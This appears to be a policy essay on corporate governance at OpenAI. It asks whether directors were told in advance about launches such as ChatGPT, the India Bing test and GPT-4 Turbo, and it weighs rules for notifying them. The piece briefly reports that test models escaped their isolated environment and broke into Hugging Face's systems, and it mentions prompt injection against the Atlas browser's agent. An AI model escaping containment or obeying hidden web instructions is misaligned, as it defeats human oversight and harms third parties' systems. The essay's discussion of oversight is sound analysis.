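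According to press accounts, the directors also received wrong information about GPT-4 before its release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that in the winter of 2022 Altman told them the Deployment Safety Board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model, and that Toner later learned it had approved only one. *OpenAI #12*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the same account, but both pieces summarise a Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey, so they count as one source.

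### Two separate disputes about safety review

Some reports of the trial wrongly link the India test to GPT-4 Turbo. According to a Business Insider article reposted by Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed GPT-4 Turbo had legal clearance to skip safety review before a launch in India. But the India test used an early version of GPT-4 in 2022, and OpenAI didn't introduce GPT-4 Turbo until November 2023. Either McCauley mixed up the two or the reporter merged separate parts of her deposition.

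Microsoft was testing a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India, with a chatbot that called itself Sydney. A user there reported on it on 23 November 2022, according to Fortune (2023), so the test began at least a week before ChatGPT came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) of the New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the new Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had also heard that Microsoft ran the test without the Deployment Safety Board's approval.

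Microsoft first denied this. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the India tests had not used any OpenAI model, and the NZ Herald's copy of Roose's article still carries the denial. After publication, Shaw reversed himself and said that Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The Deployment Safety Board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. Microsoft's admission settles the main fact, since the company had no reason to make it if it was untrue.

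What Altman knew is less clear. Mowshowitz writes that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without approval, but Roose reported nothing that strong. Altman may have found out late too, since Kokotajlo said the safety board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and Microsoft itself had to do "more research" before it could say which model it had used.

The firmer complaint, also from Hagey, is that Altman did not tell the directors about the missing approval. McCauley reportedly heard about it from an employee as she left a board meeting in December 2022. That conversation may also be the source of the story that an employee asked a director whether the board knew about ChatGPT's release.

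Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers did not think a new model needed to go before the safety board, according to *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, based on an earlier magazine report.

The claim that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review is much less certain. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that it had, and Mowshowitz writes as if it had. He thought that skipping the review was "not crazy" in this case but that lying about the lawyers' opinion was unacceptable. According to AI Directory, however, Murati testified that she checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure the model went through the safety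 board.

If so, Altman wrongly told a colleague that she could skip the review, but she did not skip it. Murati gave her account under oath, so it deserves more weight than an assumption in a lawyer's question. Altman may also have misunderstood what the lawyers told him.

### A more capable model

A model that can do new things may be dangerous in ways that nobody has tested for, and OpenAI's nonprofit existed above all to oversee progress towards AGI. Telling the outside directors about more capable models would also have taken little effort. Microsoft explains that it and OpenAI had defined capability thresholds, and that a model which crossed one went to the Deployment Safety Board before it was first released or used in other products. Managers could have emailed the directors at the same point.

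Labenz comes closest to favouring this trigger. He thought GPT-4 was so important that any director who did not bother to try it was at fault. He also thought the board would have had reason to doubt Altman's candour if Altman had not made that importance clear.

Managers could avoid the rule by calling a new model an update, or by choosing tests on which it scores just below the threshold. Even honest managers would have trouble deciding whether GPT-4 Turbo counted as a new model, because it was an improved version of one the public already had.

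The bigger problem is that this trigger would not have covered ChatGPT, which seemed to perform about as well as the existing GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's capability tests. The directors were already hearing about more capable models, at least in outline.

### A large new audience

Toner's and Zilis's complaints about ChatGPT are really about releasing a product to a large audience, though neither proposed a rule. New users can bring new problems even when the model is old. Notifying the board of every change that affects a large audience would be a greater burden for bigger companies, because one with hundreds of millions of users makes such a change almost every week. A sensible rule would therefore cover the first time a new group of people gets access and leave out later updates.

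The obvious way to define a large audience is by number of users. Suppose managers must notify the board of any release with at least one million expected users. Their best guess for a new chatbot is 100,000, which was also the highest guess in the staff betting pool. If "expected" means the best guess, they don't have to tell the board about it.

But "expected" can also mean the average of all the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the managers see a 98 percent chance of 100,000 users and a 2 percent chance of 100 million:

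0.98 × 100,000 + 0.02 × 100,000,000 = 98,000 + 2,000,000 = 2,098,000

This is more than twice the threshold, so they must tell the board. Almost all of the total comes from an outcome they think almost certainly won't happen. Even a chance of about 0.9 percent would be enough to reach one million.

The calculation is a good argument against relying on best guesses, but it would make a poor rule. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have considered a 2 percent chance of 100 million users, and we think of 100 million now because ChatGPT reached it. A manager who would rather not write to the board could also put the chance at 0.5 percent. Nobody could prove that estimate wrong, and it would lower the average to about 600,000 users, which is below the threshold.

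A better test would be whether members of the public can sign up for free without the company choosing them. Under this test, OpenAI would have had to notify the board about ChatGPT even if everyone at the company had expected only 500 users. Managers might try to avoid the rule with a waiting list or a nominal fee, so they should also have to notify the board before removing either.

### An exception to safety review

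Two of Musk's witnesses come closest to favouring this trigger. Schizer told the jury that a safety review has to happen if one is needed. "What matters is the process issue," he said, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that the model in the India test was not a huge risk in itself, but that the company needed to set strong precedents while the technology was still fairly weak. Fan and Nguyen's proposal for a board safety committee would give managers an obvious place to send such reports.

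Part-time directors cannot check a model themselves, so they depend on the people who do. When managers skip the check, the directors lose the main thing they were relying on, even if the model turns out to be safe. Skipped checks should be rare, so reporting them should take little time. If they are so common that the emails become a burden, the directors need to know that too.

A manager can avoid this rule by saying that the review never applied, so there was no exception to report. Murati's testimony describes roughly this. The rule should therefore also cover any decision that a release does not need review, and whoever made the decision should report it. Under this rule, Kwon would have had to write to the directors himself about GPT-4 Turbo, and a mistaken account of his opinion would probably have been corrected within a day.

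The India test is a harder case, because OpenAI's managers could not give the board notice of a test if they did not know about it. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not revealing at first that it had tested the chatbot in India. OpenAI would have needed a contract requiring Microsoft to report its tests in advance, and a rule requiring managers to tell the directors promptly about any breach they discovered afterwards.

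### A change in direction

Most boards would say that strategy is their responsibility. A nonprofit board has a particular reason to care about it, because an organisation can drift from its mission without breaking a safety rule. Campbell told the court that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined in 2021 and became more focused on products over time. She did not propose that managers give notice of such changes, but this trigger is meant to cover them.

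Changes of direction usually happen over time. Managers can divide one into steps that each look too small to report, and they may do this without meaning to. In November 2022 the people running the ChatGPT launch thought of it as a way to gather research data, though it looks like a turning point now. They could have read a rule about changes of direction and honestly concluded that it didn't apply to them.

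A vague rule also wastes time, because people have to argue about what it covers. The board would probably do better to discuss strategy at fixed times, perhaps twice a year, using a list of recent and planned releases. The list would make it easier to see when several small steps add up to a change.

### No surprises

Under a "no surprises" rule, managers tell directors about anything that a journalist, a regulator or a friend might soon ask them about. A director who first hears of something from a stranger cannot explain it, and may reasonably wonder what else managers have left out. Toner complained of this kind of surprise in her remark about Twitter, but neither she nor Schizer nor Labenz asked for such a rule. One advantage of the rule is that it can cover events nobody thought of when writing the other rules.

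Its serious flaw is that it again relies on managers to predict what will interest the public. It may also lead them to focus on what is embarrassing, so that the board hears about a celebrity's complaint but not about a dangerous model that no reporter has heard of. A better question is whether people would ask the directors about the matter if it became public. That question would cover the India test, which Microsoft kept quiet.

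### The triggers tested on four releases

| Trigger | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | India test | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Yes | No, because similar models were already available | Yes, because it used an early GPT-4 | Arguable, because it was an update |
| Large new audience or free public access | Not at first, because OpenAI charged for it | Yes | Not by size, though it reached ordinary Bing users | No, because it went mainly to existing customers |
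| Exception to safety review | Only if OpenAI went ahead with features that lacked approval | Unclear, because nobody has said whether the safety board reviewed it | Yes | Yes, if the rule covers claims that no review is needed |
| Change in direction | No | Yes in hindsight, but managers would probably have disagreed | Arguable | No |
| No surprises | Yes | Only if managers foresaw the public interest | Yes, once OpenAI knew about it | Yes, for the dispute over review |
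| What the outside directors heard beforehand | A demonstration about nine months ahead | Nothing from management | Apparently nothing | Unclear |

No single trigger clearly applies to all four releases. The first three together would cover them all, as long as the audience rule is based on access rather than forecasts and the safety rule includes decisions that no review is needed.

Of the three rules, only the access rule clearly applies to ChatGPT. In early 2022, a sensible AI safety expert might well have advised a board to write its rules with dangerous capabilities in mind. A board that followed this advice could still have learned of ChatGPT on Twitter.

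The other two triggers add little in these cases. "No surprises" is still useful as a general expectation, as long as nobody relies on it alone.

### The case against telling directors more

Managers are most likely to object that notice would cause delay, but it takes far less time than approval. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI had sent its six outside directors twenty notices a year. If each notice took a manager an hour to write and each director fifteen minutes to read, the notices would take 50 hours a year in total. Each director would spend five of those hours reading, about 3 percent of the 156 hours in a year at three hours a week. If the same twenty releases had each waited two weeks for the board's approval, the delays would have added up to 40 weeks.

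Notice can turn into approval in practice, because a chief executive who gets a worried reply from a director may feel unable to go ahead. The rule could say that managers need not wait for an answer. Some pauses would still be worthwhile, such as when a director spots a real problem the week before a launch. On paper, OpenAI has since given its board much more than notice. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported guidelines that let the board hold back a model its executives consider safe. Directors need to know about a release beforehand to use that power.

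Leaks are a more reasonable worry. If OpenAI was racing Anthropic, a director who mentioned the chatbot to the wrong person could have lost the company its lead. Managers might have worried about this because of Zilis's ties to Musk, for example.

Directors have duties of confidentiality, and at least one of them took hers seriously. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she had mostly avoided commenting on a false report about why the board dismissed Altman, because she did not want to get ahead of OpenAI's announcements about its research. Friends and relatives of OpenAI's staff also already had the ChatGPT prototype, so telling six more people would not have made a leak much more likely. If the company thinks one director has a conflict of interest, it can deal with that director separately and still inform the others.

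Fear of leaks can itself weaken oversight. When OpenAI removed Labenz from the testing group, it discredited one of the few people who had tried to tell a director what he had found.

Another objection is that directors may not understand what they read. This is somewhat true of information about capability, since a page of test scores would mean little to most people. But the questions that ChatGPT raised, such as who would be able to use it and whether anyone had reviewed its safety, are much easier to understand.

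The most serious objection to advance notice is that it can give directors false comfort, and GPT-4 is good evidence for this. The directors had seen an impressive demonstration months ahead, and at least one of them apparently felt well enough informed not to try the model. The chief executive then told them that the safety board had approved three enhancements. If Hagey is right, it had approved only one. More emails from him would not have fixed that, and might have made the directors feel safer than they were.

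Better notice can reduce this problem but not remove it. Managers could attach the safety board's written decision instead of summarising it, and give the directors access to the model. Toner reportedly discovered the problem with the enhancements by asking for the paperwork, which she could do because she already knew about GPT-4.

Finally, giving directors notice can make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. If a launch goes badly, the chief executive can say that the directors knew about it and did not object. Schizer's description of a board and a chief executive "partnering", in the article that Sarkari Forms reposted, could encourage this confusion, although he was arguing for more openness. The board can adopt a rule that notice is not consent and that the executive remains responsible for the decision, but the directors' knowledge would still matter.

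People who accept the job of overseeing a company should expect to answer for what they do with the information they get. If Altman had emailed the outside directors on 16 November 2022, Toner could not have complained that she learned about ChatGPT on Twitter, and she might have had to explain why she didn't ask how the team had tested it.

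## Would a launch like ChatGPT reach the overseers beforehand today?

OpenAI's nonprofit directors can now stop a release on safety grounds, but only if they know it is coming. OpenAI has explained fairly clearly what its managers tell the directors about important new models, but it has been much vaguer about new products built on old models, such as ChatGPT at its launch.

### What the Safety and Security Committee hears

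The Safety and Security Committee is responsible for most of this work. The board created it in May 2024, the month of Toner's interview, to make recommendations on safety, and Altman was one of its first members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September it became an independent oversight committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it.

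OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for "major model releases". The committee and the full board could then delay a release until the company had dealt with their concerns. The committee would also receive regular reports on current and future models and meet safety and security staff.

The restructuring of October 2025 made these powers more secure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose it, and in return OpenAI made a series of commitments to them. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the committee would belong to the OpenAI Foundation rather than to OpenAI Group, the business that makes the products. The two would sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety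 and security. The committee can halt the release of "models or AI systems" even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

On paper, then, the overseers have gone from having no published right to be told of a launch to having something close to the power to approve one. Kolter described the change more modestly in an Associated Press interview republished by Fortune (2025), saying that the committee could "request delays of model releases" and that the agreements largely confirmed the authority it already had.

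The committee seems to use that authority. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for more data before "final review" had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. These requests are good evidence that the committee hears about at least some models before their release.

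### Who the overseers are

Not For Private Gain listed ten Foundation directors in early September 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the eleventh a few days later.

| Foundation directors, September 2026 | On the Safety and Security Committee? | On the OpenAI Group board? |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano | Yes | No, but both may observe |
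| Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Yes | Yes |
| Bret Taylor, Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Adebayo Ogunlesi, David Vélez and Robin Vince | No | Yes |

Of the current directors, only Altman and D'Angelo were on the board when ChatGPT came out. Altman is now the only executive on the board, which had three in 2022.

Christiano's appointment also met a deadline. The conditions published in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the Group's board, including the committee's chair. Kolter was the only such director until Christiano joined.

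The other nine directors sit on both boards. Critics of the restructuring dislike this overlap because the same people have to oversee the business and run it. But one advantage is that if management tells the Group's board about a launch, nearly all of the Foundation's directors hear about it too.

### Running the 2022 launch through today's rules

Suppose that OpenAI has a model that business customers have been using for eight months. A small team tunes it for a new kind of conversation and plans to put it on a free web page in two weeks. The staff expect about 100,000 users, and nobody thinks that the model could help anyone build a weapon. The committee might hear about the launch in several ways:

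| Route | What would trigger it | Would it work here? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety review | A plausible chance of severe harm that existing safeguards do not cover | Probably not |
| Briefing by management | A "major model release" | Probably not, if managers expect little |
| The committee's approval right | An action relating to safety and security | Unclear, because the contract is not public |
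| The Group's board | Management tells that board | Only if management chooses to |
| Contact with staff | Somebody mentions it | Perhaps |

The team would begin with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's rules for deciding whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI was still applying these rules in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest danger level for hacking.

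The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It applies to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A release needs review if it could plausibly reach a danger threshold in one of these areas and no earlier safeguards report covers the risk.

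OpenAI's examples include "every frontier model" it plans to release to outsiders, which would have covered the model eight months earlier, when business customers first got it. They also include a significant change in how the company makes an existing model available, if the change means that the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. Opening a model to the whole public would not count as such a change if those reports found that the model could not help anyone make a weapon, because that finding holds however many people use the model.

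The tuning would probably not trigger a review either. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a model fine-tuned from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to think it has become significantly more capable, and ChatGPT fits the ordinary case quite well.

The answer would be different for a more dangerous model. One safeguard OpenAI lists is giving a model only to people it trusts. If the company had relied on this for the business version, releasing the model on a free public page would remove the safeguard, and the old report would no longer apply. So a new audience matters under the framework only when it affects one of the three dangers. The framework doesn't cover cheating at school or confident wrong answers about a medical symptom, however many people they affect.

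If it were unclear whether the framework covered the launch, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders and staff, would decide. But someone would have to ask the group first, and a team that thinks of its product as a small experiment might not. Even if the group reviewed the launch, the directors might not be told beforehand. The group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or someone he chooses decides. OpenAI promises the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports, which is weaker than a promise to tell it about each decision beforehand.

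### Is a chatbot a "major model release"?

The promise to brief the committee on "major model releases" is more direct, and OpenAI (2025) used the same phrase in an update on its voluntary safety commitments. Neither document defines "major" in the passages about the committee. If it means a big step in capability, neither the imagined launch nor ChatGPT qualifies. If it means a release with a large impact, managers have to forecast that impact, which OpenAI's staff got badly wrong in 2022.

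The word "model" is also a problem. ChatGPT ran on a newly tuned model, so a careful manager might have counted it as a model release. But Mayne remembered it as the same thing with an easier interface, and people who thought of it that way would have seen no model release to report.

The California memorandum has better wording because it covers "AI systems" as well as models, and a chat page with its own content filter is an AI system on any ordinary reading. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) went further and reported that the committee could stop a new "product", though that was the newspaper's paraphrase of a statement by Delaware's attorney general. Under either wording, the committee could halt a launch like ChatGPT if it saw a safety problem.

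It is less clear that anyone would have to tell the committee beforehand. A right to approve something normally implies a right to hear about it first, so the committee should get notice of every action the contract covers. But Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security". The term could cover any new way of releasing AI to the public, or only the three dangers in the framework.

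The definition also matters because, on safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and not the interests of stockholders. Under this rule, they could have treated the commercial value of beating Anthropic to the market as a reason to hurry the 2022 launch if it had counted as ordinary business, but not if it had counted as a safety and security matter.

In the same memorandum, OpenAI agreed that the Foundation would give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state. The memorandum sets no notice period for telling the attorney general or the committee about product launches.

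### The chair's right to information

The most promising route is the Group's board. Kolter may attend all of its meetings, and he receives everything its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are told about AI safety and security. *The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)* reported this as a right to all the safety information that directors receive. Toner's only similar written right was a director's general right to inspect records.

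But Kolter's right depends on what management tells the Group's directors. As far as anyone has shown, no directors were sent a document about the launch in 2022, so a right to copies would not have helped the outside directors. If Altman told nobody on the Group's board about a small free trial, there would be nothing for Kolter to get a copy of.

In practice he would probably hear about such a launch beforehand. OpenAI is much larger now, reporters watch it closely, and after ChatGPT no one there could easily dismiss a free chatbot as too small to mention. Altman also knows what happened last time. These are good reasons to expect notice of a big consumer launch, but weaker reasons to expect notice of a product that everybody underestimates.

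Staff could also tell the committee informally, and its regular contact with safety teams makes this easier than it was in 2022. But many safety employees did not know about the ChatGPT launch beforehand, and employees may now be more nervous about speaking up. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, after OpenAI had dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. They feared that the company's messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had fired them for a breach of trust, not for raising safety concerns. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear could keep some staff from contacting the committee.

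The committee's members are part-time, as Toner was. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them oversee the business. The campaigners also raised a much more serious case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Warning signs had appeared since May, and it is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about them. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring and tends to read gaps in the record unfavourably, but it is right that OpenAI could easily fill this one.

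### Is the gap a mistake?

The present rules would work well for a model like GPT-4 and are weakest for a product like ChatGPT.

This is defensible, because a committee of five part-time members has to choose what to worry about, and a model that can break into well-protected computers is more dangerous than a free web page. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three years. Someone with estimates close to these will not want to spend the committee's meetings on consumer apps.

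OpenAI's plans have a similar focus. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would revise the framework, and the changes it described were about monitoring, alignment and security for more capable models. Those changes are a sensible response to the Hugging Face incident, but they would not make overseers any more likely to hear beforehand about a launch like the one in 2022.

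The defence is convincing about the committee's meetings but much less so about notice, which takes very little time. The full Foundation board could receive notice instead of the committee, since a product's effect on schools or patients is part of the mission even if it isn't a matter for safety specialists.

### Sora, Atlas and ChatGPT Health

OpenAI has since released several consumer products that raise this problem. The Sora app, released in September 2025, let people make short AI videos and share them in a feed. Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, followed in October. ChatGPT Health, announced in January 2026, let people connect their medical records and fitness apps to the chatbot.

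The Sora app is the easiest case because it launched with a new video model, Sora 2, which managers could well have treated as a major model release and briefed the committee on. But that briefing might have covered little about the app, and it was the app's feed that put fake videos of real people in front of a large audience.

Atlas is closer to ChatGPT. People could already use the chatbot in any browser, and OpenAI already had an agent that could operate websites for them. Building both into the browser let the chatbot see the pages people visited and gave attackers who hide malicious instructions in web pages a new target. The framework can require a new review for a "significant new feature", so the agent would have been a reason to ask for one, at least for the risk of cyberattacks.

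ChatGPT Health is the hardest to fit into the rules. Its most obvious risks are bad medical advice and leaks of private records. Neither is among the framework's three dangers, even if bad advice harmed thousands of people one at a time. It was also the only one of these products launched after the October 2025 undertakings, so a broad reading of "safety and security" would have mattered most here.

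Kolter's testimony does not show whether the committee knew about any of the three products beforehand. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he spoke only of models and named none. The campaigners complain that they do not know when or why the committee used its powers, and they have asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on its mission. A dated list of the releases the committee reviewed would show whether it knew about each product before launch.

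Products for teenagers are a partial exception. OpenAI promised the attorneys general that it would keep working to reduce risks to teens, which gave its managers a specific reason to involve the overseers before it introduced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. But the promise does not require OpenAI to tell its directors about a launch.

### How Anthropic's rule differs

Anthropic, whose chatbot OpenAI was reportedly racing in 2022, is overseen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its board. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its counterpart to OpenAI's framework, the chief executive and another senior officer decided whether a model was safe enough to deploy. If they approved a model after a full assessment, they had to share their decision and the report behind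 it with the board and the Trust before deploying it.

That was a clearer duty of notice than OpenAI's promise of visibility, and the overseers got the report itself instead of a manager's summary. But it applied only to models notably more capable than those Anthropic had already assessed. A free chat page for an old model would have fallen outside it, for much the same reason that it would probably fall outside OpenAI's rules. Anthropic has revised the policy since 2024, so this comparison may not hold for the current version.

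### Would California's law make the launch public?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the time they deploy it. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so even when the law applies, a director might learn of a release only when the public does.

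The law probably would not apply to a launch like ChatGPT. A new web page is not a new model, and light tuning may not count as a substantial change. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, far more than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to the law, Fortune (2026) reported, but the aim was to raise safety and security standards, not to have products announced early.

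SB 53 could still help the directors indirectly. According to Not For Private Gain, a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with the law. If the Foundation's directors had the company add a promise to notify them before any product opens to the general public, a chief executive who didn't notify them might be breaking the law as well as a company rule.
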